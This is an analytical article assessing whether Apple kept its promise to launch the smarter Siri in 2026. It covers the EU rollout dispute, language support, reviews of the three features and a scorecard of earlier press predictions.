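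The same press release lists restrictions that nobody had discussed in February. Children under 13 cannot use Siri AI. Apple also limits daily use, and the limits vary with the complexity of a request and how busy Apple's servers are. Customers will be able to pay for more use "in the future". Apple had not said in 2024 that the smarter Siri would be unlimited, but someone who bought a phone for it might reasonably have expected not to reach a limit.

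### The European Union and China

Apple said in June that iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union would not get Siri AI with iOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, the company blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open parts of their platforms to competitors. It said regulators had rejected all its proposals for offering Siri AI in the EU "while safely supporting other virtual assistants." Mac and Vision Pro owners in the EU could still get it.

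The EU replied that Apple itself had decided to withhold Siri AI, according to *DMA 法害 Siri AI 無法在歐盟推出* (2026) on the Taiwanese technology site TechNews. The European Commission later published a question-and-answer page. Its account differed considerably from Apple's, according to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) on the French site MacGeneration.

Both sides could be describing the same facts. If the law lets Apple release Siri AI only if rival assistants get similar access to the phone, Apple can say the law stopped it and the Commission can say Apple chose not to comply. Whether Apple's safety concerns justify that choice is a separate dispute, and it matters little to someone in Munich who bought an iPhone for its Siri features. In late October, Siri AI was still unavailable in the EU on the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. In a statement quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026),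 Apple said it was working "constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path forward," but it gave no date.

Apple said in June that the regulators had been turning down its proposals "over the past several months". Those months may well have included February, when Apple told CNBC that the new Siri was on track for 2026. If so, Apple already had reason to think that iPhone owners in 27 countries might not get it that year, and leaving countries out of its answer was more than a technicality. This is hardly proof of bad faith, because CNBC had not asked about Europe, as far as its reports show, and negotiations can still succeed after several months.

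*Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate* (Holt, 2026) reports that Siri AI's availability in China was also unresolved on release day. Apple's October announcement had given mainland Chinese users little reason to expect it in 2026, since it promised support for traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, but not for the simplified Chinese used on the mainland.

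Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages, counting the two forms of Chinese separately. Siri AI supported six of them at the end of October and was due to support ten by the end of December. That would still leave out simplified Chinese, Danish, Dutch, German, Italian and Swedish. The last five are spoken mainly in the EU, while Norwegian, which was due by December, comes from a country outside it. Apple seems to have put off the languages whose speakers mostly couldn't use Siri AI on an iPhone anyway. German speakers in Switzerland, which is not in the EU, also had to wait.

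### The three features and how well they work

The examples Apple gave in September closely resemble those of June 2024.

| Feature | Apple's example in 2024 | Apple's example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal context | Finding out when Mom's flight lands | Finding a relative's suggestion in messages and the matching recipe in an old email |
| Onscreen awareness | Adding an address from a message to a contact card | Adding the home games on a team's website to the calendar |
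| Actions inside apps | Sending the barbecue photos to Malia | Editing and sharing a set of photos |

Siri has to do more in the recipe example than in the flight example. After finding the message and the email, it adds the ingredients to a grocery list in the Reminders app, according to the press release reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026). But Apple also had attractive examples in 2024, so the reviews are better evidence of what it delivered.

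Reviews of Siri's handling of personal context are favorable. In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), the technology writer David Pogue put 125 requests to the new Siri, including "What's my driver's license number?" and "What are people waiting on me for?" He found it "so much better than you think" and wrote that he had largely stopped opening apps. In *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (Snell, 2026), Jason Snell agreed that Siri AI "really works" but said it was not perfect. His main difficulty was remembering to use it, after years of learning not to.

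Onscreen awareness also seems to work. Tsai quotes Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch as saying that he had barely used Siri except for timers and alarms, but now used it repeatedly for complex requests and to understand what was on the screen.

The in-app actions were the least complete. Apple had promised them in 2024 for other companies' apps as well as its own. At release, users could text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible, but Apple said they could "continue" to do these things, so they were not really new. Drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook, searching for homework in Notability and adding a restaurant to Tripsy were to come "soon". Viticci nevertheless thought Siri AI beat its competitors here, because it could do things in apps that no other company's assistant could. The actions were simple and the results not always perfect.

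Reviewers were less impressed by the AI itself. Viticci found Apple's models "subpar compared to the competition" and could not imagine Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple questions. Siri AI also lacked an agent mode, in which an assistant works through a long task by itself. These are weaknesses in an assistant released in late 2026, but Apple had promised in 2024 to help users with their own messages, photos and apps, and reviewers found Siri AI best at this. Apple had not promised an agent or a match for ChatGPT.

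Some of the faults Gurman described in February may have survived in a milder form. Testers had complained that Siri was too slow to handle requests. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the finished product "really capable software" but found it slow at a few simple tasks, such as pausing audio, which took several seconds. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica noticed that most requests on a Mac failed without an internet connection, because Siri mainly used a model on Apple's servers. That might explain some of the slowness, although pausing audio shouldn't require a server.

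This evidence does not include a failure rate to compare with the 20 to 33 percent that the head of Siri reported to his staff in 2025. The reviewers chose their own requests and are more skilled with technology than most customers. Still, several who had stopped expecting anything from Siri changed their habits, which would be surprising if it got a quarter of their requests wrong.

### Apple's statement under a loose and a strict standard

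Under a loose standard, Apple launched the new Siri if some users received it in 2026. Apple easily met that standard, even without counting the developers who tried it in June, because members of the public had all three features in September.

A strict standard would require finished, widely available software, which Apple had not delivered by November. The software was still a beta, iPhone owners in the EU could not use it, and several of the languages Apple Intelligence supports had no release date. The four languages due by the end of December would make it more widely available but would not be enough to meet the standard.

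But Apple never promised as much as the strict standard requires. It announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024 as a beta in US English, so anyone who read that announcement could have expected a similar launch for the smarter Siri. Leaving out the EU is harder to excuse this way, because few customers would take "launch in 2026" to exclude a market of about 450 million people.

A fairer test, between these two, is whether an ordinary customer with an eligible phone could use all three features by the end of 2026 in a country where Apple had used them to sell the phone. Customers in the United States could, usually without a wait since early November, but customers in Germany could not. In the longer form of the promise, which Steve Kovach reported on CNBC, the update would come "as promised by the end of this year". Apple mostly kept that promise for Americans but broke it for iPhone owners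 in the EU.

A release in September makes the simplest explanation of Apple's February statement more likely: Apple had already decided on iOS 27, or at least knew it could fall back on it, and gave CNBC the only date it was willing to defend. It does not prove that Apple was confident in February, since companies sometimes meet dates they privately doubted. Investors were right to rely on the statement as an assurance about 2026, but anyone who took it as a denial that the spring release was in trouble was misled by an inference, not by anything CNBC reported Apple as saying.

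### The Bloomberg report and the other February claims

Gurman had written that features planned for iOS 26.4 might move to iOS 26.5 or iOS 27. None arrived in iOS 26.4 or iOS 26.5, and all three came with iOS 27. His main claim was correct, and the delay was the longest he had suggested.

| Claim in February | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new Siri was on track for 2026 (Apple, through CNBC) | Beta released on 14 September | Correct |
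| Siri features might miss iOS 26.4 (Gurman) | All three missed it | Correct |
| Some might arrive in iOS 26.5 (Gurman) | None did | A possibility that did not come about |
| Some might wait for iOS 27 (Gurman) | All three did | Correct, but too cautious |
| Apple might label the personal-data feature a preview (Gurman) | Apple labeled all of Siri AI a beta | Nearly correct |
| Apple had left itself room for another delay (heise) | It used six months of that room | Correct |
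| A late Siri might make the planned chatbot late (Mayo) | Both came with iOS 27 | Wrong |
| Apple might be unable to fix Siri even with Google's help (Siegler) | Reviewers found that it works | Too pessimistic |

Most of Gurman's claims were about what might happen, which made them hard to get wrong. He deserves credit mainly for the specific claims that could be checked. He reported that the March plan was in trouble while Apple was declining to comment, and he named an architecture whose name appeared in Apple's software seven months later. He also suggested that personal context and the in-app actions would arrive later than the rest. Apple released everything together, though that may only mean that it held back what was ready sooner.

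Apple released the 2024 features and the planned chatbot together, instead of one after the other as in the plan heise had described. Siri AI has its own app, which saves past conversations and syncs them across a user's devices. Viticci found the app about two years behind other chatbots. Mayo's worry was reasonable in February, but merging the projects let Apple avoid a late chatbot. It also made customers wait six more months for the features Apple had promised first.

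Siegler's doubts had also seemed well founded given Apple's record, and the pessimists were right about everything before September. The people inside Apple who had reportedly not expected the features until 2027 were also too pessimistic.

### Apple's shares after the presentation

Apple's largest reported share moves that summer were the falls of 25 June and 31 July, which had little to do with Siri. Both came after the company presented Siri AI, and by 31 July anyone willing to install test software could try the new assistant.

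These falls don't show what investors thought of Siri AI, since a good product can raise a share price while higher memory prices lower it by more. But they make it more plausible that memory prices caused much of the February fall.
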